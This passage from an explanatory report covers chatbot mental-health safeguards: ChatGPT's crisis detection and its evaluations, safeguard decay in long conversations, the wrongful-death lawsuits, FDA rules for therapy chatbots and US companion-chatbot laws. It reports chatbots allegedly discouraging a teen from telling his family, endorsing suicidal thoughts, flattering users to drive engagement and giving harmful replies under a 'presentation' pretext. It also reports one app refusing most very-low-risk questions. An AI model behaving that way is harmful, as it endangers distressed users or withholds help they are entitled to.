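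False alarms also annoy customers. With the first detector, eight million people a week might see a helpline they didn't need or get a more cautious reply than they wanted. A company trying to increase daily use, as OpenAI was in late 2025, has a reason to reduce false alarms, and it can do so by raising the detector's threshold, which leaves its list of safety features unchanged. If that cut the share of at-risk users found from 90% to 70%, the system would miss another 240,000 people each week. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but it would be hard to notice unless the company published how many people its detectors miss.

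OpenAI checks how safeguards affect ordinary users. When it tested safety summaries, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is a sensible test for overreaction, as long as OpenAI can still keep a safeguard that people dislike. The company has also said it will keep adjusting its break reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". Users might most like the reminders that are easiest to ignore, so OpenAI would also need to measure whether people take a break.

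### Tests on scripted and simulated conversations

Most public evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards comes from tests without real users. Researchers send prepared messages or have another language model play a person in distress, and clinicians or software rate the replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) modelled its scenarios on reported cases, including that of the Belgian man who had used Chai, and kept the full history of each conversation so that earlier messages could influence later replies.

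To test its October 2025 update, OpenAI had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's. It also used software to score more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject against its own definitions of a good reply.

| Subject | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Software score, August GPT-5 | Software score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
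| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

Both methods suggest a real improvement. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the remaining failures are not typical of everyday use. But the software scores are high partly because OpenAI trained the model on the same definitions it used for the test. The clinicians, who are a better check, agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so a software score of 97% is more a measure of how closely the model follows OpenAI's definitions than of how good its replies are.

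Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better and tailored its advice to the condition. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its four-week study also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but it still struggled with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

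Average scores can hide brief but dangerous failures. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran a conversation with a simulated 17-year-old in acute distress five times on each model. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognising the crisis, above the study's warning level of 5. But its score fell to 3.6 early on, when the teenager was disclosing self-harm, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often such failures would happen.

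Newer models are not always safer. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models questions about suicide and self-harm from an earlier study. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of them, GPT-5.1 to 44%, GPT-5.2 to 29% and Ash to 0.4%. When the researchers added that the information was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%, and the GPT models' rates ranged from 13% to 54%. On two other safety tests, all of these models scored close to 100%. A company could therefore report a nearly perfect score or a much worse one for the same model, depending on which test it chose.

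Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, which competes with ChatGPT for people seeking support. They tested the GPT models directly, without the routing and other safeguards that ChatGPT adds. Some of Ash's apparent safety may also be excessive caution. In another test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions about suicide that clinicians considered very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them.

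### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, the company wrote, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. This weakness is serious because some of the most distressed users talk for hours. Vasan's team found a related problem in GPT-5, which could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

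One likely cause is that a language model reads the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply. If it has already played along with a dark idea, going further fits the text so far. Developers also do much of their safety training on short examples. In a more general test, Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user press three open models for dangerous medical or weapons information. The models' first replies were safe 85–100% of the time, but after about 50 exchanges only 15–44% were safe.

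Long conversations would be riskier even if the model didn't get worse as they went on, because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 10 replies has about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. With 500 replies, the chance is about 39%.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. If this means the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds. The two tests used different conversations, and OpenAI designed the later one around risks that become clear only gradually. Still, the result suggests that the 95% figure was a poor measure of safety in these harder cases.

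Across several separate conversations, the gain for suicide and self-harm was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at the time. The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as suicidal in later chats.

Real users also express distress in ways that test writers don't expect. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger, and when the person later used only the code, the app's safety classifier did not flag the messages. In a sample of 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Having two layers evidently helped, though this kind of review measures what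 the chatbot wrote, not what the person did next.

OpenAI would have to follow real people to learn about outcomes, because a simulated user can't phone a friend, sleep better or stop answering. It could introduce a new safeguard to users in random order over several weeks, until everyone had it. During that time, it could ask users who had the safeguard and those still waiting for it about their mood and whether they had talked to anyone. Deaths are too rare for such a trial to detect a difference, but it could show whether more people in distress talked to another person.

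### The lawsuits in San Francisco

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Fortune reports that they allege the company's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because OpenAI put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

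OpenAI replied in November that his death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. His history makes it harder to establish what ChatGPT contributed. The referrals support OpenAI's case less, because they also show that ChatGPT kept detecting the danger while the conversations went on.

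OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms prohibited teenagers from using the product without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). But OpenAI had not yet introduced age verification, and terms of use are unlikely to deter a suicidal person. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. The families can answer that ChatGPT's replies came from OpenAI's own model.

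In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the order moved cases from several counties to San Francisco so that one court could handle their shared questions before trial. Each family keeps its own claim. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft.

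By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, well after OpenAI had introduced parental alerts and its October update. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father said they had never worried about the technology. Parents must switch on the alerts, and those who aren't worried may not do so.

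A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that a design defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability would not apply. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case let similar claims about design go ahead.

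Other cases are proceeding separately. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit over two deaths because the California proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, and the eight states that sued in October mainly argue instead that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to increase engagement and dependency.

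OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, because the first court filings often leave out important circumstances. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The detection records may matter a great deal when one does. Families can use a flagged message to show that OpenAI knew of a danger, and OpenAI can use the referral that followed to show that it responded. If courts gave weight only to the flagged messages, companies would have a reason to look less carefully for distress.

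## The FDA: judging a therapy chatbot as a medical device

OpenAI, Luka and Character.AI released their chatbots without having to show a regulator that they were safe or helped anyone. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in the US as a treatment for depression faces stricter rules, because software can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Which rules apply depends largely on what the company says its chatbot is for.

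### How a claim turns a chatbot into a device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's advisers, defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. A company that promotes an app to people with depression therefore can't avoid the rules just by saying the app is not a medical device.

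In 2016 Congress excluded software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a medical device if it is unrelated to any disease, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that still counts as a device, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

The table shows how the FDA would probably treat four claims about stress and anxiety. The first three cases assume that the product is low-risk.

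| What the maker says the software does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or helps people manage stress | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Wellness product, and the FDA does not enforce device rules |
| Gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a coping "skill of the day" | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
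| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device, and the rules apply |

The second example comes from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2019), the previous edition of the guidance. The January 2026 edition left much of the policy unchanged, according to Nguyen and Trigg's *The FDA Opens a Wider Door for Wellness Wearables* (2026). The main change let more wearable devices, such as watches that estimate blood pressure, qualify as wellness products.

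Suppose a company sells one chatbot under two names, advertising Evenings as help with everyday stress and Recovery as a treatment for major depression. Both give the same reply to a man who says he hasn't got out of bed for three days. The company would need clinical evidence before it could sell Recovery, and afterwards it would have to report certain adverse events to the FDA. It could probably release Evenings right away, even if it expected many depressed people to use it.

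A wellness product must also be low-risk. It can't be implanted or penetrate the skin, and it can't use a technology, such as a laser, that might endanger people without specific controls. Whether a chatbot meets this last condition is debatable, since a bad reply to a suicidal person can be dangerous. Some users of Ash, a wellness app, write about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The 2026 guidance doesn't specifically address AI products (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, 2026), so their makers have to judge how the condition applies. The 2019 edition of the guidance warned that wellness status does not show that a product is safe or effective.

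### What the FDA has authorised

A company whose chatbot is subject to review has three main routes. For a low- to moderate-risk product, it can show that the chatbot is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a route called 510(k). If no such device exists, it can request De Novo classification, which creates a new category. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

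By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none was for mental health. It had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI. These include programmes for insomnia, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and most require a prescription. A therapy chatbot built on a language model differs considerably from these programmes, so its maker might struggle to use the 510(k) route.

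A year later the FDA still had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. GAO reports that two companies advertise FDA designations that allow faster review for narrow medical uses. Like Woebot's "breakthrough" designation, these don't guarantee authorisation, but a customer could easily mistake one for approval.

### The prescription chatbot of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, to consider a hypothetical chatbot that runs on a language model and imitates conversation with a human therapist. In the scenario, a doctor prescribes it to an adult with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy. The patient uses it alone at home.

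The chatbot would be this patient's only therapy. Existing computerised therapy devices generally supplement a clinician's care, so the clinician may notice if the patient gets worse. The committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, because substance use or a metabolic condition can also cause psychiatric symptoms. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee also wanted the clinician and patient to agree in advance what to do if symptoms worsened. It suggested a one-tap button to connect the patient to further help.

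#### What a trial should measure

The committee recommended that trials measure how well patients function in daily life and other outcomes they report themselves, in addition to the PHQ-9 depression score. A patient whose score falls from 16 to 10 may still be unable to work, and a trial that used only the PHQ-9 would not detect this. The committee also wanted few restrictions on who could take part, so that participants would resemble the product's eventual users.

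Waiting lists may not be suitable controls for trials of therapy chatbots. The FDA's briefing paper describes a tougher comparison, a sham version that matches the real product in everything except the therapeutic element. Participants spend as much time on the sham as on the real product and shouldn't be able to tell which they have. The close match matters because people in mental health trials often improve substantially on a placebo.

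Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by 6 points with a therapy chatbot, by 5 with a sham chatbot that makes friendly conversation, and by 2.5 on a waiting list. The therapy chatbot's effect is 3.5 points measured against the waiting list but only 1 point against the sham. Nobody knows how much of Therabot's advantage over its waiting list would remain if it were compared with a sham.

A good sham is hard to design for a chatbot, though. Feeling heard may be part of how the treatment works, and a friendly sham would also make participants feel heard, so the trial would measure only what the therapy techniques add. With a dull sham, participants might guess which version they had and drop out of the trial. Adding a third group that uses an established digital programme would help show whether the chatbot improves on a treatment patients can already get.

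The committee also wanted analyses to include adverse events and false negatives, cases where the chatbot misses a sign of danger. Small trials measure false negatives very imprecisely. If ten participants in a trial become suicidal and the chatbot misses one of them, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly range from under 1% to about 45%. Researchers would need to combine a large trial with tests on conversations that clinicians had already assessed.

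#### Engagement and overuse

The FDA's summary of the meeting states that the relationship between engagement, adherence to treatment, symptoms and clinical outcomes "may not be well understood". The committee considered it important to investigate this relationship before a product goes on sale.

Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, told the committee why this matters to insurers and other payers. They worry that few people keep using most digital tools, and that generative AI will increase use without clinical benefit. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also records members' concerns about commercial incentives and dependence.

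The committee recommended that labels warn patients about overuse, and it discussed having the device monitor and limit screen time. A company could test such a limit by randomly assigning patients to different daily maximums and comparing their symptoms and functioning. The best limit might be quite high, since patients who stop after two minutes get little treatment.

Labels should also clearly state that the patient is talking to AI, what the product is for and how to get help in a crisis. But Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, and Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings at all.

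#### After the chatbot goes on sale

The committee wanted monitoring after sale to track the same kinds of evidence as the trials over time. This could include engagement, adherence, symptoms, and adverse events reported by patients and clinicians. The company would also have to watch for declining performance and for uses the FDA had not authorised.

Tracking symptoms as well as engagement would let the company distinguish Ana, who recovered while talking to a chatbot every evening, from Ben, who got worse. The company would also have to contact patients who stopped using the product, since some might have stopped because it was harming them.

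The committee wanted prescribers to have information about their patients' use of the chatbot. A doctor who saw that a patient had begun talking to it for four hours a night could call the patient. But patients might confide less if they expected their doctor to read everything. A weekly summary of use and symptom scores, with a separate alert for serious danger, would give the doctor much of what they need without exposing every conversation.

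### Selling it without a prescription, or to children

The FDA then asked the committee to consider riskier versions of the same chatbot. The table summarises the committee's response to three over-the-counter versions and one for younger patients.

| Version | Additional problem | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| For adults with diagnosed depression, without a prescription | Nobody checks who is using it or how ill they are | Mild cases only, confirmation of the diagnosis, and results as good as with supervision |
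| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | It must rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | It has more ways to confuse or miss a condition | Stronger evidence still, several methods of assessment and long-term research |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or younger | Maturity varies, and family circumstances complicate treatment | Large trials involving child specialists, and designs suited to each age group |

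Showing that an unsupervised chatbot works as well as a supervised one takes a large trial. Suppose researchers want to show that the unsupervised version is no more than one PHQ-9 point worse, and scores have a standard deviation of 5. If the two versions are equally good, the researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of success. They would need only about 45 in each group to detect a three-point advantage over a waiting list. A company that wants to lower the cost of its product by removing the clinician therefore has to pay for a much larger trial.

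The committee wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials of the more autonomous versions. Independence would address one of the main objections to the Therabot trial. A longer trial could show whether patients relapse or come to depend on the chatbot.

A mistaken diagnosis could harm a patient even if every later reply was kind and sensible. Someone who feels low and exhausted may have a thyroid disorder, and months of talking about negative thoughts would delay a blood test. The committee judged that the AI systems of 2025 could not reliably diagnose such patients. Models have improved a lot since then, but a company would still have to show that its chatbot asks real patients the right questions and refers them for tests when necessary.

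Members were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised or over-the-counter version for minors. They acknowledged that a chatbot could teach coping skills to teenagers who can't see a therapist, sometimes because their parents object, but they wanted clinicians to oversee its use continuously. This is a much higher standard than applies to the general-purpose chatbots that many teenagers already ask for advice.

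### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about all medical devices that use generative AI, rather than the draft guidance many companies had expected after the meeting. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* emphasises that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to the law firm Covington, formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

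The paper sorts software functions by how independently they act, from giving information to taking action without a person, and by how serious the consequences of an error would be. A chatbot that explains cognitive behavioural therapy would rank low on both scales, while one that treats severe depression and decides by itself whether to alert a doctor would rank high, so the FDA might demand stronger evidence and closer monitoring for it. Functions that patients use directly may also need tighter controls, because patients are less likely than clinicians to spot an error (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

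These scales would help the FDA compare devices, but they don't determine whether a chatbot is a device. Covington considers this a critical gap for developers. Under the two-scale system, Recovery might face strict requirements while Evenings still faces none, even though both run on identical software.

The FDA is also considering an assessment modeled on how doctors qualify. Traditional software testing covers a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but people can type almost anything to a chatbot, and it can reply in many ways. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an alternative in which the company would first run the finished product through benchmark tests and then confirm its performance in clinical use. The choice of benchmark would matter a lot, because a model can do almost perfectly on one safety test and badly on another,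 as the GPT-5 models did.

Many therapy chatbots will run on a model that another company can change. If the supplier made its model more flattering, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the therapy chatbot might change too, without any action by its maker. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. It also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, which device makers could cite in their applications. This would help reviewers understand the model, but the device maker would still have to test the finished product after each significant update.

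The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Rare harms may appear only when many people use a product, so some monitoring is needed under any system. But early users bear the risk, and monitoring protects later users only if the company finds problems quickly and the FDA acts on them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are looser than they should be.

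The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely (RAPS's *GenAI*). The US Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but warned that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, asked for joint federal and state "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under supervision. It also wants makers to be able to agree on future changes with the FDA in advance (Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026)).

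ATA Action and groups representing healthcare providers agree that manufacturers should be accountable for their devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that the provider groups think developers are best placed to evaluate these tools. Providers also have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument is reasonable for a therapy chatbot that patients use at home, because a doctor who prescribes it can't check its replies before the patient reads them.

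### Treating patients while collecting evidence

The FDA is already testing a more permissive approach in a pilot called TEMPO. Selected manufacturers can skip some of the usual pre-sale requirements while they collect data on patients through Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The first participant, announced in July 2026, was Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*).

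The pilot also includes mental health companies such as SonderMind and Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A patient can therefore receive treatment from generative AI through TEMPO even though the FDA has not authorised any such treatment for general sale.

TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that ties part of its payment to whether patients' health improves. This gives companies a better incentive than a fee for each user or each minute of conversation. But it could encourage them to enrol people who were likely to recover anyway, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of any improvement the product caused. They could address this by randomly choosing which clinics start first and comparing their patients with those at clinics still waiting. Even then, results from older patients might not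 apply to the young adults who use chatbots most.

A company can limit what a language model decides. In UpDoc's FDA-cleared diabetes product, fixed rules, rather than the language model, set the patient's dose. Reviewers can check such rules one by one, for example by confirming that the same blood sugar readings always lead to the same dose.

A therapy chatbot is harder to divide this way because its words are the treatment. Fixed rules could still decide when to show a crisis line, when to alert the prescriber and which exercise comes next, among other important decisions, while the language model handled the rest of the conversation. This would make the chatbot easier to test, but might also make it more like the scripted Woebot.

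In the UK, too, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. The February 2025 guidance on digital mental health products from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also takes into account how sophisticated a product's functions are. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately advises the health service on which treatments to use. It can recommend a promising product for a limited period, through an early value assessment, while researchers collect more evidence. In 2023 it used these assessments to conditionally recommend several digital therapies for depression and anxiety. These were structured programmes with support from a clinician, so the recommendations are not evidence for a chatbot used without one.

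### Strict review or faster access

Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued at the 2025 meeting that chatbots for serious disorders should go through rigorous trials before sale. He warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He also feared that companies could use an authorisation to shield themselves from people they had harmed. Zuckerman added that the agency doesn't have enough staff to keep evaluating products that constantly change.

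This case is strongest for severe depression. A patient who trusts an ineffective chatbot may put off a treatment that works, and the patient and the company may both fail to notice. FDA authorisation would also make people trust the product more, so a mistaken authorisation could do more harm than an unproven claim in an app store.

The best argument for faster access is that people are already using chatbots that nobody has reviewed. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, told the committee that its rules should take this into account. He opposed limiting products to a single diagnosis or requiring a prescription in every case, and he wanted developers to test their models continuously while the FDA audited their methods. If a product like Therabot is safer than what patients use now, a two-year delay leaves them with the less safe one. But this argument assumes that the reviewed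 product is safer and that patients would switch to it instead of using both.

Regulatory costs can also force products off the market when their makers were trying to meet a clinical standard, as Woebot's founder says happened to her company. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face a patchwork of rules. Some states have already restricted or banned AI therapy.

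Strict review can also push companies to make weaker claims. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in the medical field are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies are focusing on uses that don't trigger review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Avoiding review this way can be legal, and a company that offers help with ordinary stress may be describing its product accurately.

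Slingshot AI made that case for Ash at the 2025 meeting. Its psychologist, Thomas Derrick Hull, argued that wellness chatbots can remain low-risk under existing rules and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new ones. The psychiatrist John Torous asked how the company separates wellness from medical use. Hull said that Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. Those notices don't stop a severely depressed person from using the app as their only treatment. Zuckerman argued that wellness and medical use overlap because a user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

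The FDA could reduce this incentive without treating every friendly chatbot as a medical device. It could state which features, such as treatment exercises for depression or repeated PHQ-9 scoring, would count as evidence of a medical purpose however the company advertises the chatbot. Companies whose chatbots had these features could start with a moderate-sized trial against an active control, then treat a limited number of patients under supervision while a larger trial continued. The FDA could describe this process in its guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, which by September 2026 it had listed among the documents it was preparing.

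## Companion-chatbot laws and bans on AI therapy

Since 2025, US states have passed two kinds of chatbot law. Companion-chatbot laws require notices, crisis referrals and protections for children. Unlike the FDA's rules for medical devices, they can apply to a chatbot whose maker claims no health benefit. Therapy laws restrict the use of AI in mental health care.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion laws and at least eight with therapy laws. Rhode Island has both, so at least 19 states had passed one or both kinds by September 2026. California and New York each added a second companion law that autumn, bringing the total to at least 22 laws. A page on an app company's website, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), gives a lower count of 18 because it includes only laws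 that Moen could read on an official source. Only New York, California and Hawaii had companion laws in force by September. The other nine states' laws take effect in 2027.

### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so it also covers companies based elsewhere.

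This law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition depends on what the product can do, not on its maker's stated purpose, so ChatGPT probably counts. TechNet, an industry group, called the definition too broad and asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview meets a social need, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

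If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish the details. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law does not set a minimum number of such users that the software must detect.

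If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. By the companies' own figures, a typical session on Chai and a typical day's use of Character.AI both last less than three hours, so the average user of either app would never see the break reminder. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, companies have a reason not to find out how old their users are.

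From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from these reports. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods. The law limits the reports to the referral count and protocols, so they don't include the results of these measurements.

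The referral count will be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have a million users, including 1,500 at risk of suicide. The first app's software finds 1,350 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 other people. The second finds only 750 and wrongly flags about 1,600. If each flagged person gets one referral, both companies report about 2,350 referrals, although the first app missed 150 people at risk and the second missed 750.

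A rising count of referrals could mean that the software has improved, that more distressed people have joined or that the chatbot is making users worse. The count also includes every referral, whether or not the user called anyone. Still, it is easy to produce and reveals no personal information, and a large company that reported almost no referrals would be asked to explain why. California could make the count more useful by also requiring companies to report their number of users, check each year for missed cases and ask users anonymously whether they contacted anyone.

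Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet warned that companies would face lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a glitch that stopped a three-hour reminder. But the plaintiff has to show an injury, so a missed reminder alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### The ban on rewards that California dropped

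The April 2025 version of the bill would also have restricted engagement techniques. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The second restriction could have applied to Chai, which chose replies that users were likely to answer. Legislators had removed both restrictions by September, and the enacted law contains nothing similar.

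They also removed a requirement to count how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. That count would have helped reveal a fault in the product, while the number of referrals mainly shows how often the software responded to something a user wrote.

Late amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and called the bill "little more than value signaling". That seems too harsh, since the law still required a crisis protocol and let injured users sue. But it left companies free to train chatbots to prolong conversations.

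### New York's first companion law

New York's first companion-chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. Like California's, it requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but its notices that users are not communicating with a human go to adults as well as children. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), an operator must give this notice when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day. It must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

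The law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins, according to Mondaq. If someone talks with a chatbot for two and a half hours, has dinner, and talks for another two and a half, the company could treat this as two interactions and never send the three-hour notice.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. A bill introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have let people sue over certain injuries. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* identifies private lawsuits as a notable difference between New York and California, where a family can sue a company under SB 243.

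### Restrictions on engagement techniques in 2026

In 2026 legislators returned to the techniques that SB 243 had not restricted. Tobey and colleagues report that ten of the twelve states' companion laws give minors extra protection. The protections generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement, such as points or rewards, and against emotional manipulation.

#### California's SB 1119

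California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". They must also prevent it from presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

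By default, a company must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots, and must turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

One message pressing a child to stay would not prove a breach, because the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results. Investigators could open accounts registered to children, say goodbye hundreds of times and count the replies that press the child to stay, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit of companion apps. They could then check company records to see whether staff knew about the problem and how they responded. A reply such as "one more thing" would be harder to challenge because it doesn't flatter the child or mention a break, though a prosecutor could argue that it discourages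 the child from taking one.

The July version of SB 1119 barred "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The enacted wording is easier to enforce because nobody has to link the flattery to engagement. It is also narrower, since a chatbot can agree with a teenager without praising her, for example when she falsely believes that all her friends hate her.

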